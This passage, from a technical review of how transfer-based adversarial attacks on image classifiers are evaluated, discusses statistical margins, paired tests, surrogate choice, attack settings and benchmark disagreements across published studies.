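| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |

The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If an attack fools the target on all 256 images, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a better approximation, gives a lower limit of 98.5%. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, uses Wilson intervals for its success rates. It also runs each attack with three seeds but takes a majority vote for each image, so 713 images count as 713 observations rather than 2,139.

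*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, makes one set of adversarial examples from the entire test set for each surrogate and attack, then tests it on every target in the same architecture family. This saves a lot of computation, but an unusually easy set of images will raise the scores on all the targets together.

Attacking all 10,000 official test images leaves no sampling error if the question is only about those images. The margins in the table apply to conclusions about handwritten digits or small photographs in general.

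#### The 256 images of Bose and colleagues

Bose and colleagues show 256 attacked images for each dataset but never state how many images they used to compute their error rates. The reported rates are a strong clue to that number. If it were 256, a single network's error rate would have to be a multiple of 1/256, so only about a quarter of the percentages with one decimal place would be possible.

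Their results on robust targets include 15 error rates for the momentum attack and the skip gradient method, which have no random element. All 15 match a whole number of images out of 256. For example, 43.4% is 111 images and 17.6% is 45. If the values were arbitrary, the odds of this would be about one in 750 million. For the three attacks with a random element, only 10 of 30 values match, roughly as many as chance would produce. Averaging over several runs would explain this, and according to the paper's main text, the team averaged five.

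The clean error rates seem to come from a larger set, perhaps all 10,000 test images, because 256 images cannot give error rates of 0.7%, 1.8% or 12.8%. The robust DenseNet-121 misclassified 21.5% of unaltered images but only 20.3% of those altered by the momentum attack. With 256 images, the margin of error on 20.3% is 4.9 percentage points, so sampling error is a simpler explanation for the difference than the attack correcting mistakes. Conditional success rates calculated from the clean and attacked error rates are also very rough for weak attacks.

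The results on ordinary targets are averages over several copies, so this check can't show how many images the paper used for them. If it again used 256, some of its smaller differences amount to only a few images.

### What the "±" means

In their table for unfamiliar architectures, Bose and colleagues give two standard deviations across the copies of a target and call this a 95.5% confidence interval. Two standard deviations describe where most individual copies fall. The margin on the average of K copies is smaller:

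$$t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where s is the standard deviation across copies and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. The multiplier is larger than 1.96 when K is small, because a few values give only a rough idea of s.

With a ResNet-18 surrogate, input diversity scored 77.4% ± 3.4 on the VGG-16 targets, so s is 1.7 points. The margin on the average is 1.2 points for ten copies or 2.1 for five (the paper gives both counts). Every copy was tested on the same images, so this margin excludes image sampling error, which could shift the result by up to about 5 points either way with 256 images. The published ±3.4 is therefore too wide for the average over copies, but probably too narrow for the attack's success rate on new images.

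Checking whether two such ranges overlap can also mislead readers. Against Inception-v3, AEG scored 88.4% ± 1.6 and input diversity scored 85.8% ± 1.6. These ranges overlap, but each score is an average over ten copies, and the margin on each average is only about 0.6 points, so AEG was ahead on those images and from that surrogate. It is less clear whether AEG would stay ahead on other images, because the 2.6-point gap amounts to fewer than seven of the 256 images.

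The appendix table for the Wide ResNet surrogate repeats the same clean error rates with half the spread. For VGG-16, it gives 11.2% ± 0.9 instead of 11.2% ± 1.8. The appendix table apparently reports one standard deviation where the other table reports two, so a reader who misses this will think the appendix results are twice as precise.

### Architectures or copies?

The momentum attack with a ResNet-18 surrogate scored 63.9% on VGG-16, 63.1% on Wide ResNet, 72.5% on DenseNet-121 and 67.9% on Inception-v3. The average is 66.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points between architectures. For four values the multiplier is 3.18, so the margin is 3.18 × 4.3/√4, or about 6.9 points. From these four results, an evaluator could conclude only that the attack's average on unfamiliar CIFAR-10 architectures is probably between 60% and 74%.

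Training more copies of the same four architectures would barely help, because copies of one architecture had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, much less than the spread between architectures. The next table shows the margin for 40 trained networks arranged in different ways, assuming the same spreads and ignoring image sampling.

| Architectures | Copies of each | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 6.9 points |
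| 8 | 5 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 2 | 2.1 points |
| 40 | 1 | 1.4 points |

These margins assume that the evaluator drew the architectures at random from all those of interest. Nobody does this, and testing 40 variants of ResNet would give a small margin that applies only to ResNets. An evaluator who can find only eight different designs should train several copies of each instead of adding near-duplicates.

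Testing a claim about one architecture or training method requires several copies of the model, each trained from a different seed. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) uses MNIST to test a way of training networks to share fewer weaknesses. One experiment uses ten models per setting and 1,000 test images, and another uses 20 pairs of models per setting and the full test set. The paper gives confidence intervals as the reason for using so many seeds.

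Copies of a network can also provide a baseline for judging whether a change in training matters. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) trained 100 copies of LeNet and measured how far an attack had to move an image to fool each one. The average distance had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the copies. The paper then measured how many standard deviations each modified network lay from this baseline, and counted a shift of three to five as low impact.

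Copies will seem to differ more when they are tested on few images. In the VGG-19 experiment with 100 targets, about 12% of the variance did not come from differences between examples. With 256 images, that variance would make equally vulnerable copies differ by about one point. Part of the 1.4-point spread may therefore be noise that a larger test set would remove.

### Comparing two attacks on the same targets and images

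An evaluator can usually compare two attacks more precisely than they can measure how well either one does, and most readers want the comparison. Input diversity beat momentum on the same four architectures by 13.5, 10.9, 14.6 and 17.9 points, an average of 14.2 with a margin of error of about 4.6. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would widen that margin to about 9.4. Pairing the scores by architecture helps because an architecture that is easy for one attack tends to be easy for the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared variation.

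Bose and colleagues' MNIST split experiment shows the same benefit. AEG succeeded on 89.5% ± 3.2 of images and TID-Attack on 85.4% ± 2.8. The ranges overlap, but AEG was significantly better in a paired t-test, which uses only the differences between paired results.

#### McNemar's test

The evaluator can also pair results by image. If two attacks alter the same images and face the same target, the images that both fool or both fail on say nothing about which attack is better. Let b be the number that only the first attack fools, and c the number that only the second fools. McNemar's test compares the two:

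$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When b + c is small, an exact version of the test computes the probability that b + c fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as b to c.

This test requires each attack's result on each image, not just the attacks' separate success rates. Against the robust ResNet-18, the rates in the paper by Bose and colleagues correspond to 45 images for the momentum attack and 51 for the skip gradient method. If the skip gradient method fooled the target on the same 45 images and six more, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.03, which is just significant. If the attacks had only 35 successes in common, the skip gradient method would have 16 of its own and the momentum attack 10, and the p-value would be 0.33. Readers can't tell these cases apart if an evaluator publishes only the totals.

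The number of images needed depends on how often the attacks disagree. Let d be the share of images on which exactly one attack succeeds, and δ the true difference in success rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the evaluator needs approximately

$$N\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

| True difference | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
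|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 images | 7,800 images | 15,700 images |
| 2 points | 980 images | 2,000 images | 3,900 images |
| 5 points | 150 images | 310 images | 620 images |

If the evaluator used separate images for each attack, detecting a 2-point difference near a 50% success rate would take about 9,800 images per attack. If both attacks are tested on the same images and their outcomes differ on 10% of them, 2,000 images are enough. Even the full CIFAR-10 test set is too small to reliably separate attacks whose success rates are one point apart and whose outcomes differ on 20% of the images.

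Related attacks often give similar results on the same images. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* reports that if one attack has to change an image a lot to fool a target, other attacks usually do too.

According to *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability* (2023), 200 to 300 images are mostly enough to distinguish two versions of an attack whose success rates differ by 5 points. This agrees with the table if the test is paired and the two versions have different outcomes on about 10% of images. But the paper describes a chi-square test, which in its usual form treats the two samples as independent. With 300 images, a 5-point gap would then be significant only if both rates were near 90% or above, or near 10% or below. Near 50%, the same gap would require about 770 images. Using 200 to 300 images may still have suited the paper's purpose, which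 was to rank many candidates roughly during an automated search.

A researcher who compares a new attack with a dozen old ones must also account for the number of tests. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *ARMOR++* applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction to its 12 comparisons. Under this rule, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/12, the next below 5%/11, and so on until one fails.

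#### Allowing for models and images together

McNemar's test treats the target model as fixed. One attack can be significantly better than another on 10,000 images against one VGG-16 but worse against a different architecture, and adding images reduces uncertainty only about that VGG-16.

The bootstrap can account for the sampling of both targets and images. The evaluator resamples the tested targets and images with replacement, recalculates the difference between the attacks, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), which concerns attacks on language models, describes a similar procedure. It resamples attack runs and test questions 10,000 times and uses the same questions for every condition, so that most of the variation in their difficulty cancels out.

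However, the bootstrap cannot make up for having few target models. For the four momentum scores, it would give a margin of about 3.7 points, roughly half the 6.9 points from the t formula, so the t formula is safer with so few architectures.

### Do different image samples give different results?

Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks on five fresh samples of 1,000 ImageNet images. The attacks' average scores ranked in the same order as on the original images, and each attack's score varied little between samples.

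The variation was bound to be small because each transfer attempt either succeeds or fails, which limits how much the average can vary. Zheng and colleagues calculate this limit in a footnote. For 1,000 images, the standard deviation can't exceed √(1/4,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, whatever the attack. The agreement in ranking is more informative, but it is based on averages over 5,000 images, so two attacks that are a point apart could still rank in the opposite order on a single set of 1,000.

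In the same study, individual images varied widely within classes in a sample of five per class. This is consistent with the stable averages, because independent variations cancel when many are averaged.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* concludes from the variation between images that different test images could give "vastly different" success rates for the same two networks. This is a real danger with small samples. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 images, with 100 adversarial examples for each. Examples from the same image tended to behave alike, with a standard deviation of 0.19 within an image compared with 0.45 overall, so the 10,000 examples carry little more information than 100 separate images. The 36% average has a margin of error of about 8 points.

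The paper's success rate appears to have fallen from 36% to at most about 27% in a later experiment with two surrogates. Both experiments used 100 randomly chosen images. The 27% limit follows from the later experiment's agreement figures of 80% and 27%, which imply that at least 73% of the matching pairs of examples fooled no target. The new surrogates may have contributed to the drop, but two samples of 100 images could differ this much by chance.

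Ozbulak and colleagues measured how much transfer rates depend on which test images are chosen. In the ImageNet attack studies they surveyed, 1,000 images seemed to be the most common test-set size. They therefore drew 1,000 images at random from their 19,025, recorded how often attacks transferred between each pair of networks, and repeated this 10,000 times. The lowest and highest transfer rates differed by up to 12.5 points between draws, and they warned that random sampling can lead to conflicting results.

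Chance explains nearly all of that range. For a success rate near 50%, the standard deviation of a 1,000-image draw from this pool is about 1.5 points. The highest and lowest results from 10,000 draws are typically about 7.7 standard deviations apart, or roughly 12 points. A study normally makes only one draw, and 95% of draws fall within about 3 points of the result for the full pool. Two papers that each draw 1,000 images could still report scores 4 points apart for the same attack, which is more than the improvement many new attacks claim.

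Ozbulak and colleagues also looked for a way to identify unusual images with little computation. They divided a network's second-highest predicted probability by its highest. Attacks transfer more often on images where this ratio is close to 1. For the PGD attack, the ratio's correlation with the number of successful transfers was 0.58. Removing the images with the highest and lowest ratios reduced the range between extreme draws from 12.5 to 7.6 points.

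Any filter would narrow the range somewhat, because samples drawn from a smaller pool share more images. Filtering also changes what the benchmark measures, since it removes the easiest and hardest images an attacker would meet. An evaluator who can attack only 1,000 images could instead group the test set by this ratio and sample from each group in proportion to its size, which reduces chance variation without excluding any kind of image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacking the whole test set is usually simpler.

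### When random selection beat the upper bound

Sampling too few surrogate–target pairs can produce odd results, as in the MNIST experiment of Mladenovic and colleagues. Their paper treats the result for the 1,000 images with the highest loss on the target as an upper bound, but with the PGD attack those images did worse (49.6%) than 1,000 random ones (67.9%).

At a 67.9% success rate on the same pairs of networks, almost 6,800 of the 10,000 test images would fool the target, and nearly all of the 1,000 with the highest loss should be among them.

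The ±18 reported for random selection seems to be a standard deviation between runs, while the ±0.8 for the upper bound seems to be a standard error. In the paper's test on a robust MNIST target, random selection of ten images had a success rate of 2.1% ± 4.5, and 4.5 points is almost exactly the standard deviation expected from chance between runs. The much smaller values in the other rows look like standard errors of an average over 1,000 runs. If so, the upper bound's ±0.8 corresponds to a standard deviation of about ±25, and both results varied widely between runs.

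If random selection had used 1,000 independently drawn pairs, its average would have a standard error of only 0.6 points, and an 18-point gap in the wrong direction would make no sense. Another result in the table suggests that it used far fewer pairs. Random selection should have the same average success whether the attacker submits 10 images or 1,000, but for FGSM it succeeded on 64.1% with 10 images and 45.7% with 1,000, and the standard deviation between runs was over 30 points. A gap that large would be unremarkable if each figure came from about ten pairs. The paper describes 1,000 reorderings of the test set, and the code may have reshuffled the images many more times than it drew new networks.

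The problem disappears when surrogate and target always have the same architecture. Random selection with PGD then succeeds on 91.1%, 90.2% and 90.0% for 10, 100 and 1,000 images, and the upper bound for 1,000 images is 97.4%. On ImageNet, where Mladenovic and colleagues could do only five runs, one of the practical selection methods with ten images again beat the upper bound, 87.5% to 82.5%. A small excess is possible even on identical pairs, because the images with the highest loss are not always the ones the target gets wrong.

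An evaluator can avoid such results by testing every method on the same pairs of networks. On small datasets, there is little reason to draw those pairs at random. Twenty networks form 380 ordered pairs of different networks, but the attacker has to make only 20 sets of adversarial images, one per surrogate. Running each set through the other 19 networks takes little compute.

Alecci and colleagues used this kind of design with 24 networks per task and collected 12,960 observations. The observations are not independent, because each network appears in many pairs as surrogate and in many others as target. One unusually weak network therefore lowers or raises dozens of results. Confidence intervals should come from resampling the 24 networks, which simulates a different outcome of training, rather than from treating each pair as a separate experiment.

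## How do the surrogate, the attack settings and the choice of images change which attack looks best?

Even with the same targets and test images, which attack ranks first can depend on the surrogate, the attack settings, and whether the attacker may choose which images to submit.

### Stopping the surrogate's training early

Most evaluators train the surrogate as fully as the targets. Miller and Vosoughi (*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, 2020) found that on CIFAR-10 this makes attacks much weaker than they could be. They trained surrogates of five architectures for 90 epochs, saving a copy after each epoch, and used many of these copies to attack separately trained targets. Their perturbation budget was 0.05, about 1.6 times the usual limit.

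In a test between two ResNet-18s, attacks transferred best from copies of the surrogate saved between epochs 20 and 40. The fully trained copy, meaning the one with the lowest validation loss, always came later, from epochs 80 to 89.

The table gives the average accuracy of five targets with different architectures under attacks generated on a ResNet-18 surrogate. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. TAP pushes the surrogate's internal activations away from those of the original image. ILA takes a finished adversarial example and strengthens its effect on one internal layer.

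| Attack | Fully trained surrogate | Best earlier copy |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM with ILA | 11.6% | 3.3% |
| Momentum with ILA | 12.1% | 3.4% |
| Momentum | 18.6% | 3.0% |
| TAP | 23.6% | 14.0% |
| I-FGSM | 25.2% | 3.1% |

With the fully trained surrogate, I-FGSM comes last, and adding ILA improves it by nearly 14 points. With the copy saved earlier in training, I-FGSM does slightly better without ILA than with it, and four of the five attacks are within half a point of each other. A benchmark that uses only fully trained surrogates can therefore give an attack a high score for solving a problem that the attacker could have avoided by stopping training sooner.

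The figures for the earlier copies are slightly optimistic, because Miller and Vosoughi picked the best epoch using results on the targets. This probably matters little, since for every attack except TAP the same epoch was best on all targets. A NoBox attacker could find that epoch by testing on other networks of their own.

The surrogate's architecture can also reverse a ranking. In another test, Miller and Vosoughi used the fully trained target networks as surrogates for one another. Adding ILA to the momentum attack cut the other targets' average accuracy from 22.1% to 9.7% with a ResNet-18 surrogate, but raised it from 18.7% to 29.1% with a MobileNetV2 surrogate.

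### Why a copy of the target is not the worst case

Miller and Vosoughi found that an undertrained surrogate can produce stronger transfer attacks than a fully trained one, although evaluators often assume that the most dangerous surrogate is one with the target's architecture and training procedure. A momentum attack from a fully trained ResNet-18 left a separately trained ResNet-18 target with 15.6% accuracy, while the same attack from a copy saved earlier in training left it with 2.2%. They also report that an undertrained surrogate with a different architecture from the target can beat a fully trained one with the same architecture.

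Two separately trained copies of a network learn mostly the same general patterns, but each also learns some details that the other doesn't. An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient exploits both the patterns and the details, but only what the surrogate shares with the target helps against the target. A surrogate from earlier in training seems to have fewer details of its own, so more of the perturbation works against the target.

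Miller and Vosoughi found that the surrogate's gradients became much more similar to the targets' after epoch 30, when the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its starting value. For many surrogate-target pairs they stayed similar until the end of training, so gradient similarity doesn't explain why later copies transferred worse. The curvature of the surrogate's loss is a better fit, because it was lowest around the best epoch and then rose, except in MobileNetV2, where stopping early helped least. High curvature suggests many small local peaks in the loss, where an attack can get stuck. This would also explain why momentum, which helps an attack escape such peaks, had its largest advantage over I-FGSM on surrogates with high curvature.

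The best time to stop training a surrogate depends on how it is trained. With several starting learning rates, the best stopping point was within about five epochs of one of the two scheduled drops in the rate. When the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell, transfer also rose and fell. Stopping early helped less with the Adam optimiser and didn't help robust surrogates. An attacker therefore can't rely on stopping a third of the way through training to get the best results.

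Stopping the surrogate's training early also helped on ImageNet. Attacks made with an earlier checkpoint of a DenseNet-121 surrogate reduced a ResNet-18 target's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 17.1% for the fully trained surrogate. With MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, stopping early made almost no difference.

### Measuring how far an image has to move

In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon measure how large a change an attack needs to fool the target. A success rate at one budget doesn't show whether the attack barely succeeded or could have succeeded with a much smaller change. They use the surrogate only to find a direction in which to alter the image, then move the image in that direction until the target misclassifies it, and record the distance.

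They compare this distance with those of two reference attacks on the same target, a white-box attack and a query attack that sees only the target's labels. If d̄ is the average distance over the test images, the score is

$$T=\frac{\bar d_{\text{query}}-\bar d_{\text{transfer}}}{\bar d_{\text{query}}-\bar d_{\text{white}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the transfer attack needs changes as small as the white-box attack's. A score of 0 means it does no better than the query attack, and a negative score means it does worse.

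Maho and colleagues used 48 ImageNet networks as both surrogates and targets, and tested attacks on 100 images that all 48 classified correctly. The attacker could use any surrogate outside the target's architecture family. For each image, the reference distances came from the best of four white-box attacks and the best of three query attacks, each with 2,000 queries.

The table gives the average scores for input diversity and two other transfer attacks. TAIG follows gradients averaged along a path to the image, and DWP attacks many versions of the surrogate, each with some weights removed.

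| Choice of surrogate | Input diversity | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| Most similar to the target | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| Best on the attacker's other networks | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| FiT (combines the two rules above) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Best possible | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

With a random surrogate, all three transfer attacks did worse than the query attack. TAIG was slightly ahead of input diversity in that setting, but input diversity led when the surrogate was well chosen. The choice of surrogate could also matter more than the choice of attack. Plain PGD with a surrogate chosen by FiT scored −0.01, better than any of the three transfer attacks with a random surrogate.

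FiT, the selection method that Maho and colleagues propose, multiplies two numbers for each surrogate. The first is the surrogate's similarity to the target, which the attacker estimates by sending the target 200 ordinary images and comparing the two models' outputs. The second is high if a small perturbation computed on the surrogate fools the attacker's other networks. The second number alone gives nearly the same scores, and the attacker can compute it without querying the target. A NoBox benchmark could therefore let attackers use it to choose their surrogates.

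The distance measure doesn't describe a NoBox attack, because the experiments stop each attack exactly where the target makes a mistake, and a real attacker could find that point only by querying the target. The score also depends on average distances, so a few difficult images can lower it a lot. To fool one target on a picture of a mouse, the best surrogate needed an average change of about 6 brightness levels per colour value, while the worst needed 88. The measure is useful for comparing the directions that different surrogates produce, but an evaluator still needs success rates at a fixed perturbation budget.

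### Steps, step size and budget

The number of steps and the step size together limit how much of the budget an attack can use. In their ImageNet benchmark, Wang and colleagues used ten steps of 1.6/255 with a budget of 16/255, so a pixel can reach the limit only if all ten steps move it the same way. If two steps go the other way, it ends up 9.6/255 from its original value. An evaluator who cut the number of steps to five without changing the step size could change each pixel by at most 8/255, half the stated budget.

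TA-Bench, the benchmark in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, uses 100 steps of 1/255 with a budget of 8/255, so an attack can reach the limit in eight steps and use the other 92 to adjust the image. More steps can help attacks that are slow to find a good perturbation, but they also give a simple attack like I-FGSM more time to overfit the surrogate. Miller and Vosoughi searched for the settings that transferred best and chose 20 steps of 0.005.

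The two benchmarks rank TAP and NAA in opposite orders, although both used a ResNet-50 surrogate. NAA, which disrupts the internal features the surrogate relies on most, was stronger in TA-Bench, where it left the targets with 70.3% accuracy compared with 81.8% for TAP. Wang and colleagues found TAP stronger, with an average success rate of 47.9% compared with 40.5% for NAA. TAP stays ahead in their results when the ResNet-50, which was also one of the targets, is left out.

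The number of steps may explain part of the disagreement. With the ten steps that Wang and colleagues allowed, NAA fooled even its own surrogate on only 84.7% of images, so it may have needed more steps. But the benchmarks also used different budgets, targets and underlying attacks, and neither tested these differences separately.

### A stronger baseline

Researchers often test a new idea by adding it to I-FGSM or the momentum attack. An improvement over these simple attacks may disappear when the attacker already uses other good methods.

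Li, Guo and colleagues compared more than 30 methods in TA-Bench. They searched for the best combination of existing ways to alter the image and update the perturbation. The one they found adds random noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. Averaged over ten surrogates, it reduced target accuracy to 42.4%, compared with 91.6% for I-FGSM. NAA, the best of the newer methods that change how the attack computes gradients, reduced accuracy only to 72.7% when added to I-FGSM.

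They then added the newer methods to this combination. The table shows target accuracy with a ResNet-50 surrogate. Like NAA, FIA disrupts important internal features. The last four methods retrain the surrogate: RFA makes it robust, DRA changes what its gradients respond to, LGV collects copies of it while training at a high learning rate, and MoreBayesian samples many slightly different versions of it.

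| Added method | With I-FGSM | With the strong combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 35.7% |
| Skip gradient method | 72.6% | 32.0% |
| NAA | 70.3% | 38.0% |
| FIA | 68.5% | 38.2% |
| LGV | 74.8% | 31.8% |
| MoreBayesian | 63.4% | 27.1% |
| DRA | 48.6% | 51.1% |
| RFA | 47.5% | 43.0% |

RFA and DRA improve I-FGSM the most, but adding either to the strong combination weakens it more than any other addition does. NAA and FIA also weaken it slightly. MoreBayesian still helps, but its advantage over adding nothing shrinks from 24.4 points with I-FGSM to 8.6 with the strong combination.

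One likely reason is that many of these methods reduce overfitting to the surrogate, and the strong combination already removes much of that overfitting. Adding more methods to it can even weaken the attack. When Li, Guo and colleagues separately added two more ways of altering the image, average target accuracy over the ten surrogates rose from 42.4% to 43.1% with one and 44.1% with the other.

They tuned each method on 500 separate images, but against the same ten networks used as targets in the main results. A NoBox attacker couldn't tune against the targets. They also tested the attacks on 15 other networks, and their conclusions largely held.

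TA-Bench also corrects for differences in computation. VT, for example, calculates gradients at 20 noisy copies of the image in every step and uses them to correct the attack's direction. Li, Guo and colleagues compared VT and two similar methods, IR and TAIG, with simple attacks that used the same kinds of image changes and the same number of gradient calculations. The simple attacks did better than all three. Most of the benefit of these methods may therefore come from averaging many gradients, rather than from the ideas their inventors emphasised.

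Attacks that train a generator did not beat the strong combination either. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, the combination left the targets with 31.1% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for the best of five generator methods. AEG was not among the five, so how it would compare is unknown.

### Newer attacks that lose to older ones

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks under common settings and found that many newer ones did worse than established baselines. One such baseline, VMI-FGSM, combines variance tuning with momentum and had an average success rate of 52.7%. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it, ten scored lower, including AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%) and AI-FGTM (36.3%). Among attacks that transform the image, DEM averaged 68.1%, and seven of the 15 listed after it did worse, including MaskBlock (41.8%).

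VMI-FGSM isn't an entirely fair baseline for attacks that calculate one gradient per step, because it calculates about 20 more. But AI-FGTM also did worse than the ordinary momentum attack (38.3%), which calculates only one per step. AdaMSI-FGM beat the momentum attack by 1.6 points.

The results for attacks on several surrogates at once are just as mixed. A plain attack on the average of four networks succeeded on 66.8% of images. Four newer attacks change how the surrogates' gradients are weighted or combined:

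| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| AdaEA | 67.1% |
| Plain average | 66.8% |
| SVRE | 66.2% |
| SMER | 65.3% |
| CWA | 59.7% |

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these four methods outperform the plain average. In their own results, only AdaEA does, by 0.3 points on a test set of 1,000 images. MoreBayesian, which they call MBA, did much better, at 74.1%. It was also the best surrogate-training method in TA-Bench's strong combination, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on one benchmark's settings.

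The choice of surrogates may explain why CWA did so poorly. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which introduced CWA, reports that the attack beat its rivals on both ordinary and robust ImageNet targets. That test used the same budget and number of steps as Wang and colleagues did, but its surrogates included robust networks, whereas theirs were four ordinary convolutional networks. CWA targets weaknesses that its surrogates share, so it may need a more varied set.

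Wang and colleagues also list several practices that can make comparisons unfair:

- Comparing an attack from one category with attacks from another. Several papers test a new image transformation only against gradient-based attacks, which are usually weaker.
- Ignoring computing cost. Many recent attacks gain strength by calculating gradients on many copies of each image.
- Using old network weights. The widely used torchvision library now offers ResNets trained with stronger data augmentation, which are harder to fool than the older versions.
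- Testing images as decimal numbers in memory, when a real attacker would usually have to save them as image files.

For the last problem, they recommend saving images as PNG or JPG before testing. PNG is safer, because JPG compression changes the pixels again and could weaken the attack or push the image past the budget.

Their advice to compare attacks mainly within categories makes sense for a researcher testing whether a new transformation improves on older ones. It is less useful for estimating a real threat, because an attacker can use any category or combine several. TA-Bench's combination shows how much stronger a combined attack can be.

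### Are queries worth the trouble?

Some attacks that combine several surrogates also query the target and use its outputs to improve the next attempt. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes one with 20 surrogates that needs an average of three queries for a successful targeted attack.

In *TransferBench*, Brau and colleagues tested attacks of this kind in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker gives each surrogate a weight and makes an adversarial image against the weighted group. If the target still classifies that image correctly, the attacker uses its output to adjust the weights and tries again. The original papers had used from three to 20 surrogates, so their results were hard to compare.

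The settings differ in how closely the surrogates resemble the target, and some use robust targets. Brau and colleagues found that attack success depended mostly on the surrogates. It was high when the surrogates were similar to the target and dropped sharply when they came from other architecture families.

Adjusting the weights brought little or no benefit, and the attacker did better by leaving them alone and using queries only to check whether an attempt had worked. An attack with queries can succeed more often simply because it gets several tries. If each try had an independent 40% chance of success, three would give a 78% chance. Real attempts on the same image are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a fair baseline should still get the same number of tries.

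The main lesson from these results is that a NoBox benchmark should compare any complicated use of several surrogates with a plain average of the same networks.

### Attackers who choose their images

In the comparisons so far, every attack was run on all the test images, but a real attacker may be able to wait for easy ones. Mladenovic and colleagues study an attacker who may submit only k images from a stream, for example to avoid detection, and must decide on each one before seeing the next.

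Mathematicians know this as the k-secretary problem, after an employer who interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. The method that Mladenovic and colleagues propose, VIRTUAL+, works as follows:

1. The attacker makes an adversarial version of each image as it arrives and records the surrogate's loss on it.
2. During the first part of the stream, the attacker submits nothing and keeps a list of the k highest losses.
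3. After that, the attacker submits any image whose loss is at least as high as the lowest on the list, and its loss replaces that entry.
4. The attacker stops after k submissions.

If the attacker could see the target's loss, VIRTUAL+ would on average achieve at least 42.7% of the highest possible total loss for k = 2 in a long stream, and at least 47.7% for k = 4. A NoBox attacker sees only the surrogate's loss. If each of the k best images has a probability of at least γ of also being among the surrogate's top k, the attacker is still guaranteed at least γ times these percentages on average.

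The table shows success rates on ordinary targets with k = 1,000, for images chosen at random and by VIRTUAL+.

| Dataset | FGSM, random | FGSM, VIRTUAL+ | PGD, random | PGD, VIRTUAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45.7% | 82.9% | 67.9% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.2% | 85.2% | 68.6% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet | 65.0% | 95.8% | 73.8% | 76.4% |

PGD is better on random images, but FGSM is better on all three datasets when the attacker can choose the images. The evidence for this reversal is stronger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, where the PGD figures are unreliable.

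Mladenovic and colleagues attribute this to how well the surrogate's loss predicts success on the target. PGD raises that loss so effectively that it is often high even for images that fail on the target, so the attacker can't use it to pick the images that will transfer. FGSM is a weaker attack, but a high loss under FGSM is a more reliable sign that the image will transfer.

#### Why these rates are not comparable with whole-test-set rates

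FGSM's 82.9% success rate on MNIST means that about 829 of the 1,000 submitted images fooled the target. If the attacker had submitted all 10,000 test images, about 4,570 would have fooled it, a success rate of 45.7%. The higher rate reflects the attacker's skill at picking images and doesn't mean that the target is vulnerable on more of them.

The result also depends on k. Let R be the success rate over all N images. The success rate S on the k submitted images can't exceed

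$$S\le\min\Big(1,\frac{NR}{k}\Big).$$

On a robust MNIST target, FGSM succeeded on 2.1% of random images, or about 210 of the 10,000. Even a perfect choice of k = 1,000 images would therefore give a success rate of only 21%. With the same attack and target, VIRTUAL+ reached 12.7% for k = 1,000, 42.2% for k = 100 and 68.2% for k = 10.

An attacker who chooses images can also benefit from mistakes the target makes on unaltered images, because Mladenovic and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success. With FGSM and k = 1,000, VIRTUAL+ succeeded on 91.7% of images against robust CIFAR-10 targets and 85.2% against ordinary ones, which makes the robust targets look weaker. However, these tests are based on the Mądry challenge, whose CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 13% of unaltered test images, or roughly 1,300. An attacker could choose 1,000 of these images and succeed on all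 of them without altering any. The surrogate's loss is likely to be high on many of the same images, so some of the 91.7% probably consists of mistakes the target would have made anyway.

An evaluator who wants to test image selection can first remove these mistakes from the stream. Every attack should then get the same stream, k and selection rule, because the rule also affects success rates. On ordinary MNIST targets with k = 1,000, FGSM's success rate was 82.9% with VIRTUAL+ but 72.3% with an older rule, SINGLE-REF.
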